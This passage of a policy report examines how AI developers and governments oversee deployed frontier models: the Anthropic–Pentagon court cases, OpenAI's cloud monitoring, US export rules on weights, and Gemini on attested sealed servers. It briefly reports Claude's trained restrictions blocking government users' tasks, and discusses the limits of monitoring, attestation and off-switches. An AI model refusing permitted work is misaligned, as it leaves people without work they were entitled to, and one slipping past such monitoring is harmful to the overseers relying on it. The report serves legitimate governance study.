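In the other known incident, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with software. The court record doesn't show what the concern was. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, still cited the question as a sign of the company's "hostile posture". A supplier to a foreign government would need a written right to ask such questions, because asking without one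 could look like interference.

Michael also objected to how Anthropic proposed to handle exceptions. By his account, the company said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call it for permission to exceed one of the two limits. Such calls would have told Anthropic about some very sensitive uses in advance, much as Microsoft presumably learned the purpose of Israeli requests during the search for hostages. Michael called this an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic denied wanting such a role and offered contract language that disclaimed any veto over operations.

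### The government's fears and two opposite rulings

Michael set out the government's case for the designation in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but did not explain how. The government later abandoned this argument in California. Its lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern", and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a new version before delivering it.

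The government kept up the original argument for longer in Washington, where Anthropic had brought a second case. Michael submitted a declaration there on how Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery. In May, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported the Pentagon's claim that the company might "pull the plug at any time".

The worry about a tampered update is harder to dismiss, because a model's behavior can't be read from its weights. Testing reduces the risk, and the government produced no evidence that its own tests would miss a hidden change. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical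 technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. A foreign government would have more cause for concern, because its supplier would answer to another state.

The two courts ruled under different laws. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found no basis for the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The judge doubted that the Pentagon saw Anthropic as a threat. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and the government later discussed how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

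The second law refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and challenges under it go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September 2026, two of the three judges in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain.

Their main reasons concerned what Anthropic does before delivery. It trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The disagreement over the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had raised a similar concern at the hearing, saying "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

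Those reasons don't depend on Anthropic being able to monitor or control a running model, so the ruling does little to undermine the company's account of what it can see. It does expose a problem with relying on trained refusals. Suppliers like them because they are part of the weights and need no outside connection, but to a customer planning a military operation, they create a risk that the model might refuse at the wrong moment. A foreign defence ministry could easily have the same concern.

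On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

### OpenAI's agreement

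OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. It accepted the condition Anthropic had refused, that the Pentagon may use its models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI still named three uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit systems. OpenAI argued that its limits were more enforceable than Anthropic's because they didn't depend mainly on a usage policy.

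OpenAI expects to enforce its limits on the Pentagon's use through cloud-only deployment and safety software that the company runs itself. It cites the same two measures for its claim that it can "independently verify" whether the Pentagon keeps to those limits. OpenAI engineers with security clearances also help the government, and cleared safety researchers are involved.

Supplying the models only through the cloud could also prevent some uses without anyone having to read prompts. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an "edge" device, a computer in the field rather than in a data centre, and its contract doesn't cover edge devices. This physical limit is useful, but it does less to restrict targeting work analysts do in a data centre before an attack.

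OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain what its classifiers record on a classified network, who reads the alerts, or whether cleared staff may report a suspected breach to executives without clearance. Limits on such reporting could matter a great deal. Google's cleared employees in Israel, for example, receive government information that they may not share with the rest of the company.

### Who decides what is lawful

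The contract language OpenAI published ties many of the limits to existing law and policy. The Pentagon may not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the Pentagon writes its own policy and could relax it later.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen its limits. The published text supports this most clearly for weapons, where it cites a Pentagon directive by its date, 25 January 2023. On surveillance, it refers to "applicable" Pentagon directives without dating them.

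The first version also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but the published extract doesn't define that phrase. On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger wording that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

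The word "intentionally" leaves a gap because, as Anthropic had warned during its own negotiations, an AI system might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also objected more broadly that surveillance could be legal and still go too far, because lawmakers had not written the rules with AI in mind. OpenAI replied that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning any. In an internal memo that reached the press, and which the California court summarised, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's reported deal "safety theater".

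Classifiers can't settle this kind of disagreement. A classifier might flag a request to search Americans' phone records, but whether the search is lawful depends on facts outside the prompt, such as how the agency got the records and what legal authority it has. OpenAI has not published a clause specifying who decides if the two sides read the law differently. It could terminate the contract over a breach, but it would first have to conclude that the US government was wrong about what the law or the contract allows.

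The Pentagon doesn't want a company making that judgement. Hegseth told Amodei at their meeting in February that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI had already supplied a model to the three US nuclear weapons laboratories in a different way. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, the company announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers there would share it with those at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

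Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in August 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had been deployed on a classified network. OpenAI has confirmed the deployment, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the three laboratories, published the same news in *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). The story of the locked briefcases and armed guard, however, comes from the press.

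Venado is a laboratory supercomputer outside OpenAI's own cloud, so OpenAI's reasons for confidence in its Pentagon agreement don't necessarily apply to it. If the laboratory runs the software around o3, OpenAI may be able to see no more than Anthropic can.

The transfer shows that a company can deliver frontier weights to a secure site without putting them on the internet. For a national vault, moving the weights may be easier than checking what researchers do with the model. The move happens once, under guard, with both sides present, while the checking continues for as long as researchers use the model.

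### Comparing the two accounts

| | Claude Gov, according to Anthropic | OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Partners' platforms and Pentagon systems | Cloud only |
| Safety software around the model | Outside Anthropic's control; it logs risk scores that Anthropic can't see | OpenAI runs and updates it |
| Company staff | Cleared engineers, if the Pentagon admits them | Cleared engineers and safety researchers |
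| Main limits on use | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Lawful use, with specific limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and some automated decisions |
| Basis for the company's account | Sworn declarations and court filings | The company's announcement |

OpenAI expects to see more than Anthropic because it runs the software around its models, while Anthropic has no access to the monitoring around Claude Gov. The models themselves have little to do with the difference, since neither Claude nor an OpenAI model automatically sends its developer a record of what users ask.

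A government that kept weights in its own vault would probably put its supplier in Anthropic's position, or a weaker one. To give the supplier the role OpenAI describes, the government would have to let a foreign company run software on a secret network and give that company's staff security clearances. Governments that want their own copy for secrecy would find both hard to accept.

Each company's account also suited its circumstances. Anthropic was defending itself against the charge that it might interfere with military systems, and OpenAI was defending a deal on terms Anthropic had refused. Both companies could be telling the truth, since they were describing different arrangements.

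Outsiders have tested Anthropic's account more thoroughly than OpenAI's. It held up in court in California against the Pentagon, which controlled the networks and had its own technical staff. The Pentagon had also audited Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended changes, and did not claim to have found any. This is good evidence that Anthropic can't reach a deployed model, although the court relied on documents and declarations rather than an independent inspection of the systems. The Pentagon's tests before deployment are evidence of how Claude behaves, but not of what officials later use it for.

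OpenAI says it can independently verify the Pentagon's use of its models. As of early December 2026, no outside test of that claim was publicly known, nor was any case in which OpenAI's monitoring had caught a forbidden use on a classified network.

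## Microsoft's Emirati data centres and the US rules on exporting weights

In 2024 Microsoft described a plan that could have sent frontier weights to another country, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI were supplying their own government. That April Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board. The two companies wanted to bring AI to markets where neither could do as well alone, starting with Kenya.

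### The second phase of the G42 deal

Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that the deal could move to a second phase in which Microsoft would export model weights, but he gave no firm date (*Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, carried in Free Malaysia Today). The export would need the Commerce Department's approval, although no US regulation restricted the export of AI models at the time.

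Microsoft had not yet worked out how to protect the weights. They could not be encrypted while a model was running, and Smith thought the promising methods for doing so were at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", which would physically separate the parts of a data centre that held the chips and weights and restrict who could enter them. This would make theft harder but reveal little about how the model was used, because people can send it questions remotely.

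Other terms required G42 to find out who was using Microsoft's technology and to stop Chinese firms from training models with it. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, which would let it seize G42's assets in many countries without going through Emirati courts. This was an unusually strong remedy, since arms suppliers mostly threaten to withhold future deliveries. But Microsoft would first have to discover the breach and then bring a claim against a company it partly owned. Smith's seat on G42's board might help Microsoft discover a breach, but it might also make bringing a claim more awkward.

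Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House foreign affairs committee, complained that lawmakers had received no comprehensive briefing, and he worried about Chinese espionage in the Emirates. According to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*, another House committee had found that G42 had extensive ties to Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research. G42 said it would remove equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and it sold its stakes in Chinese companies. A fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly took over those investments.

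### The assurance agreement

Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which binds the two companies but not their governments. Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had drafted the agreement in close consultation with both governments and had adapted it after hearing from members of Congress and their staff. The companies promise to meet or exceed US standards in areas including cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers' identities.

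Microsoft has said little about how anyone checks these promises. It described a "strong compliance infrastructure" based on industry best practice and auditing standards, but didn't name an auditor, publish any findings or say what would breach the terms on responsible AI. Those terms matter most for judging how a model is used. An auditor can test a lock or a customer database against an established standard, but would need a much more specific rule to decide whether a government agency had used a model irresponsibly.

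### Chips went to the Emirates, and weights probably did too

In September 2024 the US government licensed the export of advanced chips to an Emirati facility that Microsoft operates. Sources told Axios that the licence required Microsoft to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China, and people on American sanctions lists. Nobody could use the site to train models for people from the embargoed countries. As the sources described them, these conditions controlled who could enter and who could train a model, but not what an Emirati agency might do with a model already running there.

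Under its licences from the Biden administration, Microsoft built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400. The actual number would be much smaller because Microsoft planned to ship newer, more powerful GB300 chips. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) noted that President Trump had said these chips would not leave the United States. G42 was still waiting for its own licences that November, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025).

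Microsoft says it uses these chips to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft itself. A chip needs a model's weights in memory to run the model, so copies of some frontier weights have probably been in the Emirates since at least 2025. But the copies are in Microsoft's own data centres, and Microsoft can update the models and suspend a customer, as it did with Unit 8200. As of early December 2026, there was no known public account of Microsoft giving G42 or the Emirati government a copy of the weights, or of the second phase having begun.

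Microsoft seems to have moved the weights abroad without giving them to another party. American officials distinguished this from handing weights over when they wrote their first rule on exporting them.

### The January 2025 rule on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last full week of the Biden administration. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses. It argued that sending advanced models abroad always carried some risk of theft or diversion, even to a reliable company in an allied country. But it accepted that American developers might need to store models overseas to serve foreign customers well.

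The law firm Gibson Dunn's guide, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), explains that the rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. It excluded published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. A government could therefore receive a model under strict conditions that would no longer apply once a more powerful open model was released.

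Exporting the covered weights required a licence for every destination in the world, but with exceptions that depended on who would hold them.

| Who would hold the weights | Where | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation based in one of 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan or Germany | In one of those 18 places | Generally no separate licence |
| A company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 | Its own facility in most other countries | No separate licence if the facility met security conditions |
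| Any other organisation | Most other countries, including the UAE | Licence needed, and officials would start from a presumption of refusal |
| Any organisation | Macau, or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China | Licence needed, with the same presumption |

Under this US export rule, Microsoft could have kept frontier weights in its own Emirati data centre if the building was secure enough. Giving G42 a copy would have required a licence that officials expected to refuse. A national vault in Britain, however, might not have needed a licence.

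Export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that the rule exempted permanent, regular employees of companies from the United States and its listed partners. An American AI company could therefore keep employing foreign researchers without applying for a licence for each one.

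### Strict on security, weaker on use

The security conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required the operator to treat weights as highly sensitive data and store them on devices that held no other organisation's data. The operator had to limit how quickly information could leave through any connection to the weights, so that nobody could gradually copy them out. The server area could not have windows, and guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The operator also had to vet anyone with access to the data centre and keep logs of how people used the models.

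An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance with the main security requirements every year and make the certificate available to the bureau. Of the arrangements described so far, this comes closest to routine independent inspection of a place where weights are stored. The certification would have provided decent evidence that the weights were hard to steal, but the assessor didn't have to examine what customers asked the model to do.

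The rule did address use, but mainly for "validated end users", data centre operators that the bureau had approved in advance to receive chips. These operators had to ensure that nobody used controlled items for human rights abuses or repression, including "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", which would probably cover an interior ministry searching journalists' records. They also had to keep compliance records for five years, hand them over on request, cooperate with the bureau's audits and report their own breaches. Twice a year they had to account for their advanced chips at each site, including any lost, damaged or resold, but the rule required no similar count of copies of the weights.

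These terms would have been hard to apply to a national vault. A validated end user had to be free of ties to military end users, which would presumably exclude a defence ministry. A company that exported weights under the licence exception didn't need to become a validated end user. That exception, set out in eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, applies only the conditions on data centre security, AI-specific security and staff vetting. Exporters of chips had to obtain a signed promise from the recipient not to use them for prohibited purposes, but this requirement didn't cover weights.

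The Bureau of Industry and Security could have added conditions on use to an individual licence, but it never had to decide what they would be, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the AI diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of withdrawal and a replacement. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 describes the rule as a "regulatory disaster" that would have suffocated the AI industry and alienated allies.

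The rule's licence exception was still in the federal code more than a year later, on 7 August 2026, and its security conditions were still there later that month. Nobody was enforcing either, so there is no evidence of how well the yearly certificates or the use conditions would have worked.

### June 2026: control by letter

The administration first tried a voluntary approach. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers of the most capable models to let the government examine them before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that officials would have 30 days with a new model before the developer gave it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A classified test of a model's cyber abilities would determine whether the order covered it. The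 Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or 30 days was too short. None of the order's tasks listed in the report concerns the export of weights.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned to compulsion, sending the letter that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the letter came three days after Fable 5's launch and that its ban on foreign nationals covered Anthropic's own employees. The 2025 rule had deliberately exempted regular staff.

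The government cited concerns about technologies essential to national security. It also disagreed with Anthropic over a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. After meeting company leaders at the G7 summit, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and the White House and the company began working on a way to judge how serious such flaws are. Fable 5 was available again after 18 days.

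The directive concerned access to models that Anthropic ran itself, so it set no precedent for what a foreign government may do with weights it already holds. It showed that the Commerce Department could restrict a named model by letter, without a published threshold, a list of countries or a period for comment. The Brennan Center (2026), an American law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic". The administration then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to PYMNTS. It quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, who described the result as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". A host state planning a vault would find it hard to negotiate because a supplier can't promise terms that the US government might change by letter.

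The written framework that the executive order required has not settled the matter. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner listed the sharing of models with foreign governments as an unknown, along with which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

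The best public clue is the White House's request in September 2026 to review new models before British government testers tried them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) carries a Reuters summary of a Politico report, which relied on a senior American official and another person familiar with the matter. The White House reportedly wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. That implies a delay in sharing rather than a ban. However, the request concerned only testing, and Britain was one of the 18 places that the 2025 rule treated most generously.

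As of early December 2026, the US was not known to have published a replacement for the 2025 rule on weights. A company that wanted to give a foreign government a copy of a model's weights would have to ask US officials what they would allow, and any checks on use would depend on the terms it could negotiate with those officials and the host state.

### Who would check exported weights

If the Commerce Department did license such an export, its own end-use checks would be the obvious way to follow up. They cover dual-use goods, while the State and Defense Departments run separate checks on weapons. In fiscal year 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries. It carried out 54 before granting a licence and the other 1,786 after shipment, to confirm that the goods had arrived and that the recipient was keeping to the terms.

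That is more than four times as many checks as the State Department started under Blue Lantern that year. But the bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it can visit only a small share of recipients. Its annual report doesn't state how many checks found a problem.

Export control officers, who are mostly experienced investigators posted to American embassies and consulates, carried out about 88% of the checks. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) counted only 11 such posts worldwide in October 2024. GAO was auditing checks on exported firearms, but the same officers inspect semiconductors and other controlled goods. Most of Africa and the Western Hemisphere had no assigned officer. Of the 36 countries where the US government saw a high risk of firearms being diverted or misused, 26 were outside any officer's area.

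The bureau fills the gaps with other staff. Between 2021 and 2023, teams of agents from the United States carried out 38% of the firearms checks, on trips of about two weeks that they had to arrange well in advance. These agents know export law but often don't know the country they are visiting. American diplomats and trade officials did another 7%, usually because somebody at the bureau had asked them for a "favor". GAO found no written agreement on what such staff needed to know or how they should do the checks.

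Trade officials also had a conflict of interest. Their main job is to promote American exports, so the same person might introduce a gun manufacturer to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor. An official who had helped an AI company win a government contract would face much the same conflict if the bureau then asked them to check on the customer.

Supervision was sometimes poor. At least twice, locally hired embassy employees inspected firearms recipients on their own in a country now classed as high-risk. This broke the bureau's policy, and the officials GAO interviewed hadn't known about the inspections. The bureau gave new officers no job-specific training, and its handbook and procedures for checks dated from 2016. GAO made 12 recommendations, which the State and Commerce Departments accepted. The bureau has since reported a major increase in enforcement staff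 in 2026.

The UAE would be one of the easier places to check because the bureau has an officer in Dubai, though that officer also covers other countries. More officers would help everywhere. But GAO was describing the difficulty of inspecting firearms, which are easier to check than model weights because an official can find them on a shelf and identify them by sight.

### What a visit can show about a chip and a file

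A chip is also fairly easy to inspect. An officer can go to the data centre named on the licence, count the servers and compare them with the exporter's records. This can reveal that servers are missing, even if the officer can't tell where they went. Such checks matter because smuggling can happen on a very large scale. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia.

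Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compares three ways to confirm where chips are. Visits work well but take a lot of labour, so they suit high-risk exports. A video tour directed by an auditor costs less but is easier to stage. The third method measures how long a chip takes to respond to signals from trusted servers at known locations. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick response shows that the chip is fairly close to the server. This method can give almost continuous information about chips in use, but little about chips still in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar suggests using it as a first alert, followed by a video check or a visit when something looks odd.

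For verifying use, the same report makes the more modest suggestion that exporters check a customer's stated plans against company records and other public information about its business. That might expose a property company ordering thousands of AI chips, but it would reveal little about an interior ministry, whose public role already includes the security work named in the licence.

An officer who visits a vault holding model weights could still confirm that the building exists, that the agency named on the licence runs it, and that guards, locks and entry records match the agreed terms. With technical help, the officer might also compare the stored file's fingerprint with that of the supplier's original. But none of this would rule out a second copy elsewhere.

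Gibson Dunn notes that when the Commerce Department wrote the 2025 rule, it thought the risk of evasion was even greater for weights than for chips, because anyone who copies weights can send them anywhere in the world instantly. Checks on chips help a little, since a second copy needs suitable hardware to run on. But confirming that chips are where they should be doesn't show which model they are running.

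Checking use is harder still, because an officer would have to read the ministry's logs and judge what each request was for. The bureau may lack the means for this. Avellar found in July 2026 that a small budget and outdated technology were making even its existing checks a struggle. The $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap, Avellar found. Avellar also suggested that independent auditors could extend the bureau's reach, but the United States had no system for accrediting them.

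## Gemini on sealed servers in government data centres

A visiting export officer can't see which model a chip is running, but Google sells a product in which the server reports some of that information. The product lets customers run Gemini models in their own buildings, on servers that are supposed to stop them from reading or copying the weights. Google named three Singapore government agencies among the early users, which makes this the closest publicly known case to a foreign government running frontier weights in its own data centre.

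### What Google sells

In April 2025, Google announced that Gemini would run on Google Distributed Cloud, a form of its cloud software for customers' own sites. The software comes in a connected version, which keeps a link to Google, and an air-gapped version without one. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) presents the offer as suited to organisations that must keep their data on their premises. The air-gapped version was already authorised for US government work at the Secret and Top Secret levels.

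Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud on 27 August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). The connected version entered preview, an early release for testing. Customers could choose between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was then Google's most capable model.

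Google's launch announcement quoted three Singapore agencies. GovTech builds the government's digital services, the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (CSIT) works for the defence ministry, and HTX develops technology for the police, immigration and prison services. CSIT had helped plan the air-gapped product and test how to install it, and its deputy chief executive said the agency looked forward to building AI agents for national security missions. Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore* reports that GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, told reporters Gemini would let the government process data for highly sensitive systems "in a specific datacentre within our control". The agencies were describing plans, and neither they nor Google mentioned any limits on how the agencies could use the model.

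In April 2026 Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, announced that it would offer Gemini on a single Dell server with eight NVIDIA chips. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat (*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026) that the server could run fully disconnected from the internet, in Cirrascale's data centres or the customer's own. "Google doesn't own this hardware," he said. "We own the hardware, or the customer owns the hardware." He also hoped to supply smaller countries where Google has no data centre.

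This is hard to reconcile with Google's own description. On the same day, Sambi (2026) announced in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that the air-gapped version runs on hardware Google supplies, while customers can use their own hardware for the connected version. The two accounts may differ on ownership only in wording, since a customer could own a machine that Google supplied. They differ more on internet access. Google Cloud's *How it works*, a guide to running Gemini on a customer's own Dell server with eight NVIDIA chips, says the server needs a constant internet connection. Cirrascale may have a disconnected arrangement that Google has not described publicly, but the only detailed account of it comes from Cirrascale, which is selling it.

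The connected product was also less finished than the publicity suggested. VentureBeat reported that Cirrascale's offer was expected to become generally available in June or July 2026. In mid-July, Google Cloud's *Order Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API* still listed the connected product as a preview, available in 15 countries, not including Singapore. Driggers called the model "full blown Gemini", but Google's guide to the connected server listed only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model than 2.5 Pro.

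### How a sealed server shows what it is running

Encryption normally protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network. But to run a model, a computer has to decrypt the weights in its memory, where an administrator with full control of the machine could ordinarily copy them. Microsoft had not yet solved this problem when it discussed exporting weights in 2024.

The chip industry has developed a protection called confidential computing, in which the processor sets aside a region of memory and encrypts it with a key that stays inside the chip. Software in that region can work with the data, but the rest of the machine, including the operating system that the administrator controls, gets only scrambled data or no access. Google runs Gemini in confidential virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software inside such a region. Intel's technology protects the work done on the main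 processor, and NVIDIA's protects the work done on the AI chips.

Before a supplier sends weights to a server in somebody else's building, it needs to use remote attestation to check that the server has this protection and that the right software is running inside it.

The procedure depends on a secret that the chip maker builds into each processor. The chip uses this secret to derive a private key, and the chip maker issues a certificate for the matching public key. The private key never leaves the chip, so only that chip can sign messages with it, and anyone with the certificate can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. Intel distributes its certificates through an online service. Customers must subscribe to it and give Google their access keys before they can order a connected server, according to Google Cloud's *Installation requirements*.

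When the virtual machine starts, the processor measures the virtual machine's software by computing a digital fingerprint of the code as it loads. Changing even one character of the code would change the fingerprint. The processor keeps these measurements in a protected record that later software can add to but can't rewrite.

The verifier then asks for a report and includes a new random number, so that the server can't reply with an old report. The server replies with the random number, the measurements and details of the chip's own security software, and signs the reply with a key that traces back to the secret in the chip. NVIDIA's AI chips can also produce their own signed reports.

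Next, the verifier checks the signature, confirms that the chip maker hasn't revoked the certificate, and compares the measurements with those expected from the software it supplied. The verifier can refuse to continue if any check fails. Otherwise, it releases the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only the virtual machine described in the report can open. The weights reach the server encrypted and become readable only inside the protected memory.

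Suppliers can arrange the last step in different ways. Google does not explain in its guides to the connected server how it stores the key for Gemini's weights or when it releases the key. It does confirm in the guides that Gemini runs in confidential virtual machines, that attestation covers both those machines and the software environment around them, and that the server contacts Google and Intel for the checks.

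### Lost contact, power cuts and tampering

Google keeps checking a connected server for as long as it runs, using a regular signal called a heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes, and a customer who can't fix the problem has to contact Google.

This security measure could also serve as an off switch. If Google stopped answering, by choice or on Washington's orders, the model would stop working about half an hour later. Anthropic has no such power over Claude on Pentagon networks. Foreign governments would see Google's control as the kind of dependence that alarmed them in June 2026.

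An air-gapped server can't send Google a heartbeat, so its protection has to work locally. Driggers told VentureBeat that on Cirrascale's server the model exists only in volatile memory, and that "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone." If someone interferes with the protected region, he said, the machine turns itself off and records the violation. It then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google before anyone can use it again.

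These are the seller's claims, and no independent test of them was publicly known as of early December 2026. Google's guides to the connected server do not mention a tamper marker. It is unclear how a disconnected server would recover from an ordinary power cut. A connected server can download the model again, and it has six large drives for the virtual machines' data, which could hold an encrypted copy. Driggers may have meant that only the readable copy disappears. A defence ministry would want to know this before relying on the machine, because if the model needed the supplier's help after every power cut, the ministry would still depend on the supplier.

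Like the seal on a missile container, the marker is useful only if somebody inspects it. An air-gapped server can't alert the supplier to tampering. If tampering shuts the machine down as described, the weights may be safe, but the supplier won't learn what happened until the customer reports it or returns the machine.

### What a valid report supports

A valid attestation report is better evidence of custody than a file's fingerprint, which can't rule out other copies. With a sealed server, a copy of the encrypted file is useless without the key. If the supplier releases that key only after a successful check, the report is evidence that the decrypted weights were loaded into protected memory on a genuine chip, under software written to keep them there.

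The report doesn't show where the chip is, but Google's own records can partly make up for this. Google collects the serial details of each connected server and its drives and sends a technician to install the software, so it knows where each machine was on the day of installation. A customer could still move the machine afterwards.

The main limit is physical access. Intel and NVIDIA don't design their confidential computing to withstand some attacks by people who have the hardware in hand, and a host state has it for as long as the server is in its building. In its publicity for Google Distributed Cloud, Google Cloud lists insiders and physical compromise among the risks to air-gapped clouds. A sealed server is therefore more reassuring in a bank than in a government data centre, where the owner may have an intelligence agency's skills and years to use them. This affects integrity and use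 as well, because every conclusion from a report depends on the chip's secret not being exposed.

Attestation was designed to verify integrity. If the measured software includes the filters and the program that loads the weights, a match shows that the server started with the supplier's versions of both. If that program also checks the fingerprint of the weights, the verifier can be fairly confident that nobody has retrained the model. But an attestation report doesn't cover anything outside the measured software, such as a program the ministry has written to send questions to Gemini. It also doesn't show that the model behaves well, because a jailbreak doesn't change any of the measurements.

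Google's guides do not list which safety filters, if any, run inside the protected region. The safety tools it advertised at launch are meant to help customers block harmful content and enforce their own policies, but a ministry that wanted to misuse the model would set those policies itself.

The air-gapped version has other integrity checks, but they mostly benefit the customer. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* tells customers to compare the fingerprint of their downloaded software with the expected value before installing it. This assures the customer that Google's software arrived intact, but gives Google no information. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Zero Trust Strategy* (2025) also describes software that automatically reverses unapproved system changes. The site's operator would run that software, and in some deployments the operator is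 the customer.

A valid report reveals almost nothing about how a customer uses Gemini. A selling point of the product is that customers can combine Gemini with their own files. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents in the customer's records and adds them to each question, so the model doesn't need retraining. HTX's chief AI officer said the agency wanted to use Gemini to connect its own data with the latest AI. An interior ministry could switch from searching server records to searching journalists' emails just by connecting a different set of files, and the server would produce the same valid report before and after.

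Evidence of use has to come from logs, and public descriptions of them vary. Sambi announced a gateway that traces and logs every request to a model, to help customers with strict compliance rules, but did not specify whether the log includes the text of the request. Driggers said that on Cirrascale's server, users' inputs disappear at the end of a session unless the customer saves them. That default protects privacy but would erase evidence an investigator needed.

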